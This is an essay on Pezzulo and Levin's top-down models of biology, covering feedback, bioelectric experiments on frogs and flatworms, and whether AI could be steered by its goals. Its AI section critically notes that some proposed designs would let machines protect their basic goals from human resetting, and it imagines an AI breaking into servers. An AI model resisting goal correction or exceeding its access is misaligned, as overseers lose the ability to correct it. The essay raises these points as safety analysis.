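# Pezzulo and Levin's top-down models in biology as an analogy for steering AI

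## What did Pezzulo and Levin argue, and what did they take from cybernetics?

A top-down model explains or controls a system through variables of the whole, such as its goal, instead of through its parts. Giovanni Pezzulo, a cognitive scientist at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Italy, and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, argued in *Top-down models in biology* (Journal of the Royal Society Interface, 2016) that biologists can often explain and control a complex living system through its goals, setpoints and information where models of its molecules alone fall short. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), a work on artificial intelligence, cites the article. For AI, the question is whether people could steer a system in a similar way, by changing its goal and letting the system work out how to reach it.

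The standard example is the salamander, which can regrow a lost leg as an adult. Pezzulo and Levin noted in a companion article, *Re-Membering the Body* (2015), that the rapid growth stops once the pattern is complete. Biologists know a great deal about the molecules this growth requires but much less about how it stops. Pezzulo, Levin, Karl Friston and Biswa Sengupta wrote in *Knowing one's place* (2015) that it was largely unknown how cells coordinate to reach the right large-scale shape and how they stop there. Having the right kinds of cell is not enough, since a teratoma, a type of tumour, can contain hair, teeth and muscle without a proper spatial arrangement.

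### The heated house

Pezzulo and Levin looked for the answer in feedback, and a heated house is the easiest place to see how feedback works. Suppose the house would settle at d degrees with the heating off. A thermostat measures the actual temperature y, compares it with the setpoint r (the value that the system acts to reach and keep), and runs the heating in proportion to the gap between them, which engineers call the error. If L is the strength of the feedback, the heating adds L·(r − y) degrees. So y = d + L·(r − y), which rearranges to

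y = (L·r + d)/(1 + L).

With L = 99, r = 20 and d = 5, the house temperature y settles at 19.85 degrees. The error is 0.15, so the heating supplies 99 × 0.15 = 14.85 degrees of warming. If a cold front lowers d by 10, the error grows to 0.25, the heating runs harder, and y drops by only 0.10. Raising the setpoint by 2 instead raises y by 1.98. This is negative feedback, in which the gap between the setpoint and the measured state drives action that shrinks the gap.

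A regulated system counteracts outside disturbances but adjusts when its setpoint changes. Someone who had never heard of thermostats might try to warm a house by bringing in a stove powerful enough to heat it by 10 degrees if it were unheated. The house would warm by only a tenth of a degree, because the heating would cut back. Turning up the thermostat would take less effort and warm the house far more.

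The formula also shows that the dial loses its advantage over the stove when feedback is weak. If L = 1, adding a degree to r has the same effect as adding a degree to d. The furnace's capacity also limits the dial. If the furnace can add at most 20 degrees and d is −5, the house stays at 15, and turning the dial up from 20 does nothing. A faulty sensor can look like a changed setpoint. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the house cools by 1.98 degrees, just as if someone had turned the dial down by 2. Nobody could tell which had happened from the room temperature alone. Anyone who claims to have rewritten a body's setpoint faces the same difficulty.

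### Where the loop came from

The use of feedback to explain purpose goes back to a 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They proposed restricting the word "teleological" to behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This includes a torpedo homing in on its target, but not a frog's strike at a fly if the frog gets no further information about the fly's position once the strike has begun. Wiener gave the field its name in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*.

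Purpose had looked like something that only minds could have, or that science should do without, but now engineers could build it into machines. Nahas (2025) doubts that this was a gain, and argues in *Organisms as Agents* that behaviourism, cybernetics and evolutionary biology all modelled purpose on artefacts. An artefact gets its purpose from somebody else, while an organism appears to have its own. A resident chose the 20 degrees in the example above, but nobody chose the shape of a salamander's leg. Natural selection is the usual explanation for that shape, but it does not set a number for the tissue to match.

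W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, argued in his law of requisite variety that a regulator needs enough different responses to handle the different disturbances it meets. If three kinds of weather call for three levels of heating, a furnace with two levels will miss the target temperature in at least one kind of weather. In a 1960 book, the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram applied the feedback loop to everyday action. In their example, a person hammering a nail tests whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes if it sticks up, tests again, and stops when it is flush. They called this unit TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. A salamander's regrowing leg seems to need the same exit step, so that growth stops when the leg is complete.

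Wiener also described the virtual governor, a regulator that is not a separate component, using the electrical grid as his example. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026), a preprint that extends the idea to coordination of all kinds, explains the mechanism. The grid's frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers draw and falls when they supply less. Each generator adjusts its output to the frequency, without information about total demand or the other generators' output. Together they balance supply and demand as though a single governor controlled the whole grid.

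The preprint stresses that no single component represents this balance. That is right about the balance, but a simple model of the grid shows that the target frequency does have a location. Let each of N equal generators supply power in proportion to the gap between its own reference frequency r and the grid's frequency f, with strength K. Total supply must equal demand D, and it follows that

f = (average of all the r's) − D/(N·K).

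The grid's setpoint is therefore an average of the settings that engineers have put into the generators. With 100 generators, raising one generator's reference by 0.1 hertz raises the grid's frequency by only 0.001 hertz, and raising it by the full 0.1 hertz means changing all 100. A virtual governor can have a real setpoint even though no single control sets it.

Pezzulo and Levin's 2016 article takes the feedback loop from cybernetics and treats goal-directed processes as cybernetic, not mystical. It also uses the idea of a virtual governor, which *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* credits to Wiener, Edmond Dewan and the 2016 article itself, among others. Dewan modelled consciousness as a virtual governor in 1976. Ashby's law and the TOTE unit belong to the same tradition and make the account more precise, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

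### The argument, step by step

Pezzulo and Levin question an assumption that they think most developmental biologists and bioengineers share, that models of molecular events will give the best understanding of a living system and the best control over it. Their first argument is that physics, engineering and neuroscience all successfully use higher-level models.

Pezzulo and Levin take the principle of least action from physics. The action of a thrown ball is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the whole flight. If the start, end and duration of the flight are fixed, slightly changing the ball's real path leaves the action unchanged to a first approximation. In simple cases, the real path is the one with the least action. A physicist can therefore work out the flight from its endpoints and duration, without following the forces from moment to moment. The same mathematics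 yields Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, so the two methods give consistent results.

This shows that a description in terms of the whole can be respectable science. It doesn't support the idea that anything is regulating the ball. If a gust of wind sends the ball to a different spot, nothing brings it back. Levin went further in 2019, in a paper with Franz Kuchling, Karl Friston and Georgi Georgiev that applied least action to growing tissue. *Forced Friends*, a critique from 2024, objects that the 2019 paper uses a version of the principle with an extra term for energy lost to friction, instead of Hamilton's, the standard one in mechanics. The objection is to the 2019 paper and not to the 2016 article, which needs least action only as a rather distant precedent.

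The steam engine governor is a closer fit. Early steam engines had to turn at a constant rate while the steam supply and the workload both varied. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* gives the example of a mill owner who did not want the engine to change speed whenever somebody attached another loom. James Watt's governor kept the speed steady with two weights on a spinning shaft. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and a linkage closes the steam valve. An engineer can predict what the engine will do from its speed, its load and the governor's adjustment, without considering the molecules of the steam.

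Pezzulo and Levin draw most on neuroscience. A brain is a network of cells that can store a goal and coordinate its activity towards it, and neuroscientists model this with control theory. People can also get results from brains without any molecular knowledge. When someone asks a guest to pass the salt, the guest's nervous system controls the muscles needed to do it. Pezzulo and Levin had proposed in 2015 that regeneration works like memory and recall. In that account, a tissue stores a pattern, an injury creates a mismatch with it, and error correction triggers the growth that restores it. They suggest that the tissue may store this information as a bioelectric pattern, the distribution of membrane voltages across its cells.

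This is more than a comparison only if bodies regulate their form. Much of the evidence that they do is that they reach the same anatomy from different starting points. In many species, an embryo split early develops into more than one complete animal. Tadpoles with experimentally rearranged faces still become frogs with normal ones. The 2015 article defines target morphology as the anatomical state that remodelling moves towards and at which growth and rearrangement stop.

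That definition is based only on behaviour, so even very simple systems meet it. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the same place from many starting points without storing a record of where the bottom is, and moving its resting place requires reshaping the bowl. Pezzulo and Levin need a state of the tissue that stores the target and that an experimenter can change without rebuilding the machinery that does the growing. In support of this, they wrote in 2015 that the target can be permanently reset in deer antlers, crabs and planarian flatworms, so the genes cannot have fixed it completely.

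The practical part of the argument depends on what they call the inverse problem. A computer can simulate the shape that a given set of rules for cells produces, but working out which rules would produce a desired shape is much harder. Twenty genes that are each either on or off allow more than a million combinations, and a real embryo has thousands of genes whose effects depend on one another. *Darwin's agential materials*, a later version of the idea from 2023, argues that models of emergence run only from the molecules up, and so leave bioengineers with nothing to adjust except the molecular rules. If the tissue is already correcting errors, bioengineers can instead change the target and let the cells reach it themselves, as a furnace does when somebody turns the dial on the thermostat.

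The complaint about one-directional models is overstated. Molecular networks are full of feedback loops, and biologists who work from the bottom up can model them. But they may lack a compact way to describe what the loops achieve together and to know which part to alter.

### Replacement or complement?

Pezzulo and Levin offered top-down models as complements to the mainstream approach, though outside readers have tended to see two camps. *AI-driven control of bioelectric signalling for real-time topological reorganization of cells* (2025), for example, sums up the 2016 article as advocacy for top-down approaches in contrast to "traditional bottom-up, molecular-centric frameworks". In the 2015 article, Pezzulo and Levin had already argued that the best model is whichever one best allows predictable changes in large-scale shape, whether it deals with genes, information, topology or a mixture.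 Their methods also rely on molecular tools, since an experimenter has to use drugs, ion channels or something similar to alter a voltage pattern. The top-down part is the choice of what to aim for, and any channel that produces the right voltage will do.

Some of the later writing claims more than the 2016 article did. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* presents managing virtual governors, rather than the molecular matter beneath them, as the roadmap for biomedicine.

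In *Emergence of informative higher scales in biological systems*, Hoel and Levin (2020) try to settle by calculation which level is more useful. They report that a large-scale model can sometimes carry more information about what causes what than a detailed one, because it averages out noise. In a toy system with four states, for example, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead at random to one of those three, and state 4 always leads to itself. If the system is set to each state equally often, its starting state carries 0.81 bits of information about the next one. If states 1, 2 and 3 are grouped as A and state 4 is called B, then A always leads to A and B to B. When the system is set to A and B equally often, its starting state carries 1 bit of information about the next.

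The gain depends on how often each state is set. Setting A and B equally often means setting state 4 half the time, whereas the first calculation set it only a quarter of the time. With that same mixture, the four-state model also carries exactly one bit, so the coarse model contains no information about these interventions that the detailed one lacks. The coarse model is simpler, though, and makes it easier for the experimenter to see which distinction makes a difference. This is a good reason to have both models, and it fits the complementary reading better than the bolder one.

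### Is a body anything like a thermostat?

Some historians and philosophers of biology think the trouble began earlier, with the setpoint itself. Claude Bernard, the French physiologist, wrote in 1865 about how the body maintains its internal environment. In the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon named this homeostasis, choosing the prefix *homeo-*, "similar", over *homo-*, "same", to leave room for variation. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* reports that William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich argued in 2024 that both men had a broader notion in mind than the one that became dominant in the middle of the twentieth century. Bechtel and Bich blame the cyberneticists, Wiener in particular, for overemphasizing negative feedback that holds a quantity at a setpoint.

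The neuroscientist Peter Sterling makes a related complaint, which is that bodies anticipate. Blood pressure, for example, can rise before an effort begins, when there is no error yet to correct. Sterling calls this allostasis, the way an organism predicts and coordinates the changing energy needs of its parts. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* adds that even Watt's governor is better understood as a device for matching energy than as one for fixing a value. The loop in the heated house also mostly matches supply to loss. When d fell by 10 degrees, the temperature hardly moved, but the warming supplied by the heating rose from 14.85 degrees to 24.75.

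Pezzulo and Levin have a fair answer to much of this. In 2015 they wrote of a "homeostatic target range", which is close to what Cannon meant. Anticipation isn't a serious problem for them either, since a household that turns the thermostat up an hour before guests arrive is using the same loop with a moving setpoint. Energy matching describes what the loop does, which is compatible with someone changing the outcome by turning the dial.

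Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015) raise a harder objection in *Biological regulation*. They reserve the word "regulation" for cases in which a dedicated subsystem, working separately from the process it controls, switches on the response. Their examples are the way bacteria steer towards food and the lac operon, a set of bacterial genes for digesting milk sugar. A network that just settles back after a disturbance does not count. By this standard, a virtual governor is not a regulator, because it exists only in the interactions among parts. One can reply that each generator in the grid contains its own governor, and that the grid as a whole gets its target from these governors. To make the same reply about a growing limb, someone would have to find equivalent governors in its cells.

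*Re SMTM*, a critique of an attempt to explain the whole brain by feedback control, argues that feedback includes more than comparing a signal with a setpoint. This helps Pezzulo and Levin answer the charge that they reduce the body to a thermostat, because a body can correct its errors in other ways. It also weakens their practical proposal. A tissue could correct its shape through many small feedbacks between neighbouring cells, without a separate record of the target that anyone could edit. An experimenter would then be back to changing the rules one at a time. Bioelectric patterns are Pezzulo and Levin's best candidate for such a record. Unlike the notion of a goal, a voltage is something an experimenter can measure, change and then leave alone to see what grows.

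## Can a body's form be changed by changing its setpoint?

Pezzulo and Levin's proposal requires that bodies reach a target form despite disturbance and that they store that form in a way an experimenter can rewrite. Successful repair, like the marble's return to the bottom of its bowl, is evidence only for the first requirement.

### Reaching the same form

Levin often cites an old experiment in which a tail grafted to a salamander's flank gradually remodelled into a limb. A limb suits that position better than a tail does, so the graft seems to have adjusted to the layout of the whole body. Other grafts have kept their original identity. *Red fluorescent Xenopus laevis* describes moving tail blastemas (the buds of cells that regrow a missing part) to the head or trunk of frog tadpoles. Tail-like structures grew in 8 of 25 animals, and the graft disappeared in the rest. *Simulation of adult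 limb regeneration with lizard tail spinal cord implants* reports that the stumps of lizard limbs grew tails after researchers implanted spinal cord from lizard tails. Neither experiment repeats the salamander graft, but they show that a body does not always convert a misplaced part into whatever belongs there.

The newt's kidney is a better-documented case. The embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts with extra sets of chromosomes, which have larger cells. The review *What determines cell size?* reports that five or six cells normally surround a developing kidney tubule, but only two did in newts with five sets of chromosomes. Those two cells flattened and curved so that the tubule kept a similar diameter. Levin (2022) describes a larger drop in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, from the usual eight to ten cells down to one. The counts disagree, but in both accounts the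 tubule keeps its structure while the cells change in number and shape.

A body part can reach a constant size without a stored target. *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* explains Fankhauser's findings through signalling molecules that spread out from a source. In the simplest model, the concentration at distance x falls as e^(−x/λ), where λ depends on how fast the molecule spreads and breaks down. If λ is 100 micrometres and a body part ends where the concentration has dropped to a tenth, the part is 230 micrometres long, which is 23 cells of 10 micrometres or about 12 cells of 20. This explains the length of a leg well, but explains less well why a cell should bend around a tubule. *What determines cell size?* infers that something senses the size of cells and adjusts their shape.

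A local rule could also explain the exit step, when a salamander's limb stops growing, without any record of a whole limb. According to *Understanding positional cues in salamander limb regeneration*, cells from different sides of the stump meet at the wound, and the mismatch between their positions makes them multiply. Suppose the cells carry labels like the hours on a clock. If a cut brings a 3 next to a 7, new cells fill in 4, 5 and 6, and growth stops because no neighbours differ by more than one.

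Results from axolotl embryos fit such a rule. If an experimenter removes half of the tissue that will become a forelimb, the remaining half can still form a normal limb. But rear halves moved to the flank grow into duplicated limbs. This is easier to explain if the cells were responding to whichever neighbours they met than if each piece were aiming at one complete limb.

### Eyes in the wrong place

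To show that a target can be rewritten, an experimenter has to change what a body builds. *Transmembrane voltage potential controls embryonic eye patterning in Xenopus laevis* (Pai, Aw and colleagues, 2012) begins with normal frog embryos, in which two small patches of cells at the front become about 10 millivolts more negative inside than their neighbours before the eyes form.

The team first tried to remove the difference. In four-cell embryos, they injected the two cells that give rise to the eyes with RNA for extra ion channels, which are proteins that let charged atoms cross a cell's membrane. They used two structurally unrelated channels, both of which make cells less negative. Eyes were malformed or missing in 48% of tadpoles with one channel and 46% with the other. The same channels had no significant effect on the eyes when the team injected the RNA into the two cells on the belly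 side.

Pai and colleagues could also vary the voltage while keeping the channel the same. At the temperatures they used, an open chloride channel pulls a cell towards a voltage of roughly

−57 × log₁₀(chloride outside ÷ chloride inside) millivolts.

Frog embryo cells contain about 60 millimoles of chloride per litre and the surrounding water about 10.5, which gives chloride an equilibrium potential of +43 millivolts. When the concentrations are equal, this potential is zero, so the channel makes the cell less positive than it does in the original water. As the team raised the chloride in the water to match the level in the cells, the share of tadpoles with malformed eyes fell from 48% to 21%.

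They then tried to make eyes elsewhere by injecting all four cells with RNA for a defective part of a potassium channel. About 20% of the embryos grew extra eye tissue, such as a lens alone, and 7.5% grew complete extra eyes, some of them on the gut or towards the tail. RNA for two proteins with no electrical role produced no extra eye tissue. Adding a channel with the opposite electrical effect cut the share with extra eye tissue from 20% to 2%. When they tested a sodium channel at four concentrations of sodium, extra eyes appeared at only one, which suggests the voltage has to fall within a narrow range.

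Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, describes tadpoles that have no eyes in their heads but can see with one on the tail. Nobody had to design the wiring, which is much of the appeal of goal-level steering. This approach changes what a system aims at and leaves the means to the system.

It's less clear that Pai and colleagues changed a setpoint. Their voltage changes triggered the growth of an organ that the embryo could already build, and voltage and genes affected each other. Changing the voltage switched on the eye gene Pax6 in new places, while blocking Pax6 disrupted the normal voltage pattern. A drug that blocks calcium channels reduced the share of embryos with extra eye tissue from 23.6% to 4.5%, so calcium probably carries the signal from the membrane to the genes.

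The Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* page distinguishes three ways voltage can affect form. A voltage pattern may resemble the anatomy that follows, as in the frog's face. It may specify an organ without resembling it, as with eyes and worm heads. Or it may trigger cells to build whatever belongs at that site. Frog leg regrowth is an example of the third. Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* describes treated frogs that regrew legs with toes, working muscles and nerves, although the applied voltage change contained no information about any of these parts. The treatment started a repair without changing the plan for the leg.

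### Worms with two heads

The flatworm experiments come closer to rewriting a setpoint, because their effects outlast the treatment. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off planarian worms and kept the trunks in octanol for three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels that connect neighbouring cells electrically. The trunks then spent the rest of the three-week regrowth period in plain water.

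A quarter of the treated worms grew a head at each end. Most of the others looked normal, but when Durant and colleagues cut these again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first cut, 23% grew two heads. Untreated worms cut to the same size always grow one head. The table gives the main results, including those for SCH-28080, a drug that makes the worms' cells more negative inside.

| Worms before the cut | Treatment after the cut | Number of worms | Result |
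|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | 593 | 25% grew two heads |
| Treated, normal-looking | Water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Treated, normal-looking | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Treated, normal-looking | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Water | 100 | 100% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Solvent only, as a control for SCH-28080 | 102 | 100% grew two heads |
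| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% returned to one head |

Octanol washes out of the worms within about a day, yet the two-headed form came back after every cut for months. The worms that SCH-28080 had returned to one head kept one head through at least four more rounds of cutting. Physiology could also override a gene's activity. The team began treating ten fragments with octanol on the second day, after cells at the rear had switched on a tail gene. By the fifth day, the signal from that gene had vanished in three fragments and weakened in three others.

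All the worms belonged to one clone, and Durant and colleagues attribute the change to physiology, with the genome unaltered. Their evidence that the genome was unaltered is indirect, because they checked the activity of selected genes and did not report sequencing whole genomes. Mutation is still an unlikely explanation, since it would have to arise in a quarter of the fragments within days, and a drug that changes voltage would have to undo it in a third of the worms. Genetic changes also tend to have little effect on planarian form. Some species reproduce by splitting and regrowing, which spreads mutations through the body, but Levin notes in a 2022 article that they regenerate almost perfectly.

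The normal-looking worms matched untreated ones in the head and tail genes that the team checked and in the distribution of dividing stem cells. But while an ordinary worm's head is less negative than its tail, these worms' tails had about the same voltage as their heads. This difference is the main evidence that voltage stores the altered plan, but the measurements focused on worms that went on to grow two heads. If the worms that grew one head had the same unusual tail voltage, it marks a shared state in which either result is possible, and if they didn't, it may mark a decision already made. The dye also revealed only the outermost layers of cells.

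### Eight simulated cells

In *Knowing one's place*, Friston, Levin, Sengupta and Pezzulo simulated how cells could assemble themselves into a target form. They gave eight identical cells the same model of a small body with a head, a trunk and a tail. The model lists the chemical signals that a cell should sense and release at each place, but no cell starts with information about its own place.

Each cell compares the signals it senses with those its model predicts, and reduces the error by revising its estimate of where it belongs and by acting. Suppose the model predicts a signal of 0.2 in the tail and 0.8 in the head, and a cell senses 0.7. The error is 0.5 if the cell belongs in the tail and 0.1 if it belongs in the head, so its estimate shifts towards the head. The cell then moves until it senses 0.8. It also starts releasing the signals of a head cell, which gives the other cells more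 information about where they belong. Every cell depends on signals from others that have not settled yet, so the simulation has all the cells reduce their errors together, weighting each error by the reliability of the signal.

The cells spread out quickly and began to differentiate around step 8 of 32. In another run, the researchers cut the group in two at step 8 and doubled the number of cells in each half. Each half then formed a whole body, though the head half did so more slowly.

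They also produced malformed bodies without changing the target. Making the cells more sensitive to an outside chemical gradient compressed the body, and weakening their response to a signal from head cells made the head smaller. These cases resemble the faulty thermometer, and the worms might too. Octanol interferes with communication between cells, so a strange body could come from bad signals as easily as from a new target.

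A simulation like this can show that errors measured cell by cell are enough to build and repair a whole form, provided that every cell has a model of that form. It cannot show that real cells have such a model, because the researchers put it there. They call the work a proof of principle and their choice of model "fairly arbitrary", and they left out cell division. They also suppose that genes encode the target, with a copy in each cell, so rewriting it would mean editing every cell. However, they mention two-headed worms as a sign that the target can change without such editing, and suggest that cells might learn parts of the model as the body grows.

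### Is voltage control really top-down?

Levin argues on the Levin Lab page that these experiments are more than bottom-up control, even though drugs and ion channels are molecules. His reason is that many different channels and ions give the same result, so experimenters can choose one only by understanding which voltage pattern the cells respond to. He compares this to programming a computer, which an observer could describe as a series of key presses without learning how to write a program.

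The frog experiments support the reply quite well, since channels that shared only their effect on voltage all changed the eyes. But this shows only that voltage is a useful variable to control, not that it encodes a setpoint. A wood stove, a gas stove and an electric heater all warm a house, but none of them is a thermostat. A stove's warmth fades after the fire goes out, while a new thermostat setting stays in force. The worms provide better evidence of this kind of lasting change than the frogs do. The two-headed worms regrew both heads long after the octanol had gone, whereas Pai and colleagues tested only whether extra eyes formed, not whether a tadpole would replace one that it lost.

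Philosophers also worry that a whole cannot act on its own parts. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, argue that causes must be distinct from their effects, and that a whole is not distinct from its parts. In their example, Hal starts a game of tennis, and his muscle cells start using more glucose. Playing tennis partly consists of nerve signals reaching his muscles. The muscles then use up their chemical fuel, and the products left over allow more glucose to enter the reactions that replace it. In their view, the game does not act downwards on the cells, because each cause acts on something at its own level and the levels are related only as whole and part.

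A worm's bioelectric pattern can be understood in the same way. The pattern consists of the voltages of the worm's cells, so a drug that changes those voltages changes the pattern. The cells then affect their genes and neighbours through ordinary chemistry.

Craver and Bechtel's argument is compatible with the practical proposal. They accept top-down language as shorthand when a mechanism backs it up, and asking Hal to play tennis remains an easy way to make his cells use glucose. They do rule out treating the goal as an extra force. By their standard, much is still missing from the explanation of the worms, because Durant and colleagues could not yet say which cells hold the altered state or how it survives repeated regrowth.

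### A setpoint or a switch?

Durant and colleagues themselves call the voltage pattern a "bistable pattern memory switch". A bistable system has two states in which it can rest, and a simple equation shows how one could remember a brief treatment. Let x describe one end of a worm, with −1 for a tail and +1 for a head, and let x change at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³.

x's rate of change is zero at both −1 and +1. If a drug pushes x from −1 to −0.1 and then washes out, x falls back to −1, but if the drug pushes x to +0.1 before washing out, x rises to +1 and stays there. A temporary push can therefore change x permanently without changing the rule that governs it.

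Such a switch would explain why a short treatment has a lasting effect, why worms grow a whole second head or none, and why another drug can reverse the result. It would only select "head" or "tail", and the genes that build heads and tails would then form that part without needing a stored picture of a worm.

Studying molecules can also reveal a simple way to change the body plan, with effects similar to those of changing voltage. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (Durant, Lobo and colleagues, 2016) recounts how other laboratories produced two-headed worms by reducing the activity of a single gene, β-catenin, and two-tailed worms by increasing it. But voltage does not seem to work only through that gene, because the voltage-altering drug SCH-28080 can suppress extra heads even when β-catenin activity is low.

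The two-state switch can still be called a setpoint in a modest sense, because two-headed worms replace a lost second head. But it only selects between forms that the worm can already build. The evidence for a rich stored target would be better if experimenters could set it to a form of their own choosing. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues, 2015) reports a partial step toward this. After octanol treatment, worms of one species regrew heads resembling those of three other species. That is a wider choice than head or tail, but the shape each worm grew was random.

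The normal-looking worms are harder to describe with a two-state switch, because each cut gives them roughly a one-in-four chance of growing a second head. If that chance stays constant, about 0.75⁴, or 32%, would still have one head after four more cuts. Durant and colleagues take this to mean that the worms' target morphology differs from their present anatomy. But their own model describes something less like a new goal than a blocked signal. In the model, a signal from the front of the worm normally ensures that the rear grows a tail. The unusual voltage in the tail blocks this signal, so chance determines whether each wound grows a head or a tail. Similarly, a car with worn brakes looks normal until somebody needs to stop, but its target speed hasn't changed. Measuring the tail voltage of every normal-looking worm before cutting it, including those that go on to grow one head, would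 test the model directly.

The frog eyes, the lasting two-headed state and the hidden change in normal-looking worms all come from Levin's own laboratory. Work from elsewhere supports the broader idea that electricity helps set a worm's front and back. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* credits Marsh and Beams with electrically controlling the head-to-tail axis of regenerating fragments in the 1940s and 1950s. Their experiments are relevant to whether voltage can direct regrowth, but much less relevant to whether it stores a lasting plan.

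## What have Levin, Pezzulo and others concluded about AI?

Four texts by Levin, Pezzulo and their co-authors apply these ideas to AI. Their advice differs, and only one of the texts takes its main concept from the 2016 article. None reports an experiment in which someone rewrote an AI system's goal, so they are arguments about what people should build or try.

### Goals for a machine made of parts

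Pezzulo and Levin's *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* is about making AI more capable, not about keeping it under control. They define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, a phrase they attribute to the psychologist William James, and draw five design principles from biology. The first four are that living things act on their own behalf from the start, grow by assembling parts that are themselves active, continually rebuild themselves, and make use of physical limits. The fifth, which is closest to the 2016 article, is that cells exchange so many signals that a goal can belong to the whole body and guide semi-autonomous parts that have no information about it.

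In some of the frog eye experiments, for example, only a few cells carried the injected RNA, and they recruited untreated neighbours to complete a lens. An AI built on this principle would consist of many modules that can each solve problems. Its designer would set a goal for the whole system, and the modules would divide the work among themselves.

Pezzulo and Levin offer this as advice for future machines. They write that most current AI systems lack such top-down control because designers usually fix a neural network's connections and learning rules in advance. This may underestimate current systems, since a written instruction can change how a language model handles everything that follows. Still, the principle has not yet been developed into a method. Their table of example milestones includes autonomy, self-assembly and rebuilding, but not collective goals. They cite the 2016 article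 only twice, for the mechanisms behind goal-directed activity and for the salamander's grafted tail.

Some of Pezzulo and Levin's advice would make machines harder to steer. They recommend AI that can generate and sustain its own goals, and they observe that organisms protect their most basic goals from change. A machine with the same protection would keep people from resetting its basic goals. Semi-autonomous parts can also stop cooperating with the whole, as cells do in cancer. Pezzulo and Levin say that "robot cancer" is not a problem for now because engineers give the parts of a machine very little autonomy, but following their advice would remove that safeguard.

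The article declares that Levin's laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to work on bio-inspired AI. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* also thanks the company in its acknowledgements. The company would benefit if AI developers accepted these arguments, though its funding doesn't make them wrong.

### Steering through prices

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* uses the 2016 article most directly, citing it for the idea of a virtual governor and for the claim that bioelectric networks hold anatomical setpoints. It argues that once AI systems work alongside people and one another, they will align with the virtual governor formed by the signals they all respond to.

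Prices are its most familiar example. Suppose 100 households each buy 5 − p loaves a week when a loaf costs p dollars, and bakers supply 100 + 100p loaves. At $2, households buy 300 loaves and bakers supply 300. Then mould ruins ten loaves, and the people who lost them want replacements. The price settles where

510 − 100p = 100 + 100p,

which is $2.05. Bakers supply five more loaves, and households cut their usual purchases by five in total. Nobody else needs to hear about the mould. The price has turned a shortage in the whole market into a small pressure on each household and baker, and each of them reduces the shortage by looking after their own budget.

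The preprint advises people who want a different result to reshape the signals instead of controlling individual agents. Governments already do this when they tax pollution or subsidise research. In the original bread market, a tax of 20 cents a loaf on bakers would raise the price to $2.10 and cut sales to 290 loaves, without anyone telling households to eat less bread.

This steers the collective without changing a setpoint. With or without the tax, the price moves until supply equals demand. The tax changes only how much of that price the bakers keep, much as the faulty thermometer cooled the house without anyone touching the dial. If a good harvest then let bakers supply 20 more loaves at every price, sales would return to 300. A system with a setpoint of 290 would bring sales back down, but in the market they would stay at 300 until the government adjusted the tax.

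The preprint concludes that people should learn to predict and shape the virtual governors that AI systems will join. It accepts that these governors may pursue objectives that don't match any person's or organisation's explicit goals. Alignment in this sense can therefore mean coordinating smoothly on something nobody wants.

The essay *Pathologies of alignment* argues that a theory of coordination needs to explain how coordination breaks down, and that economies and bodies fail in the same ways. The preprint describes participation as "incentivized, not obligatory", which means agents can leave. It defers to future work the question of when they will reject their governor. That question is central to AI safety because a price restrains only those who have to pay it. An AI that could break into other people's servers would have little reason to respond to the price of computing.

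### Is there no other way to align?

The preprint makes a much stronger claim, that this is the only way decentralised systems can align if their components do not represent the system's goals. Its reason is that parts which receive no signal of the system's error cannot reliably correct it. That is nearly true by definition, but parts can coordinate without correcting any system-wide error. For example, drivers can avoid head-on collisions by all keeping to the left, without needing a running count of near misses.

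The clock-face rule for regrowing a salamander's limb raises a similar difficulty, since each cell compares itself only with its neighbours. A mismatch between neighbours could be counted as a signal about the whole limb, but if every useful interaction counts as such a signal, the claim can't be wrong and is of very little use to an engineer. The preprint already applies the concept very broadly, including to the centre of gravity of a hollow sphere, which has no agents responding to signals.

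An operator can tell every AI agent in a team what the team should achieve, and the agents can then use that description when they plan. The argument does not cover such a team because of its condition about representing goals. The preprint still concludes that the answer to whom AI systems will align with is always a virtual governor.

The preprint also draws on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. The theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. In its usual form, the rule must respect unanimous preferences, and the group's order for any two options must depend only on how members order those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship satisfies all these conditions. The preprint compares the virtual governor to a "dictator" spread across the system's signals.

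Unlike a virtual governor, however, Arrow's dictator is an actual member of the group, whose preferences win even when everyone else disagrees. A group can also rank options consistently without a dictator if it relaxes one of Arrow's other conditions. Suppose five voters each give two points to their favourite option and one to their second choice. Three rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6, without a dictator. But if the two voters move C to last place, A wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Arrow's theorem shows that a group must accept either a flaw of this kind or a dictator, not that every coherent collective has a dictator hidden in its signals.

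### Cancer and the size of a goal

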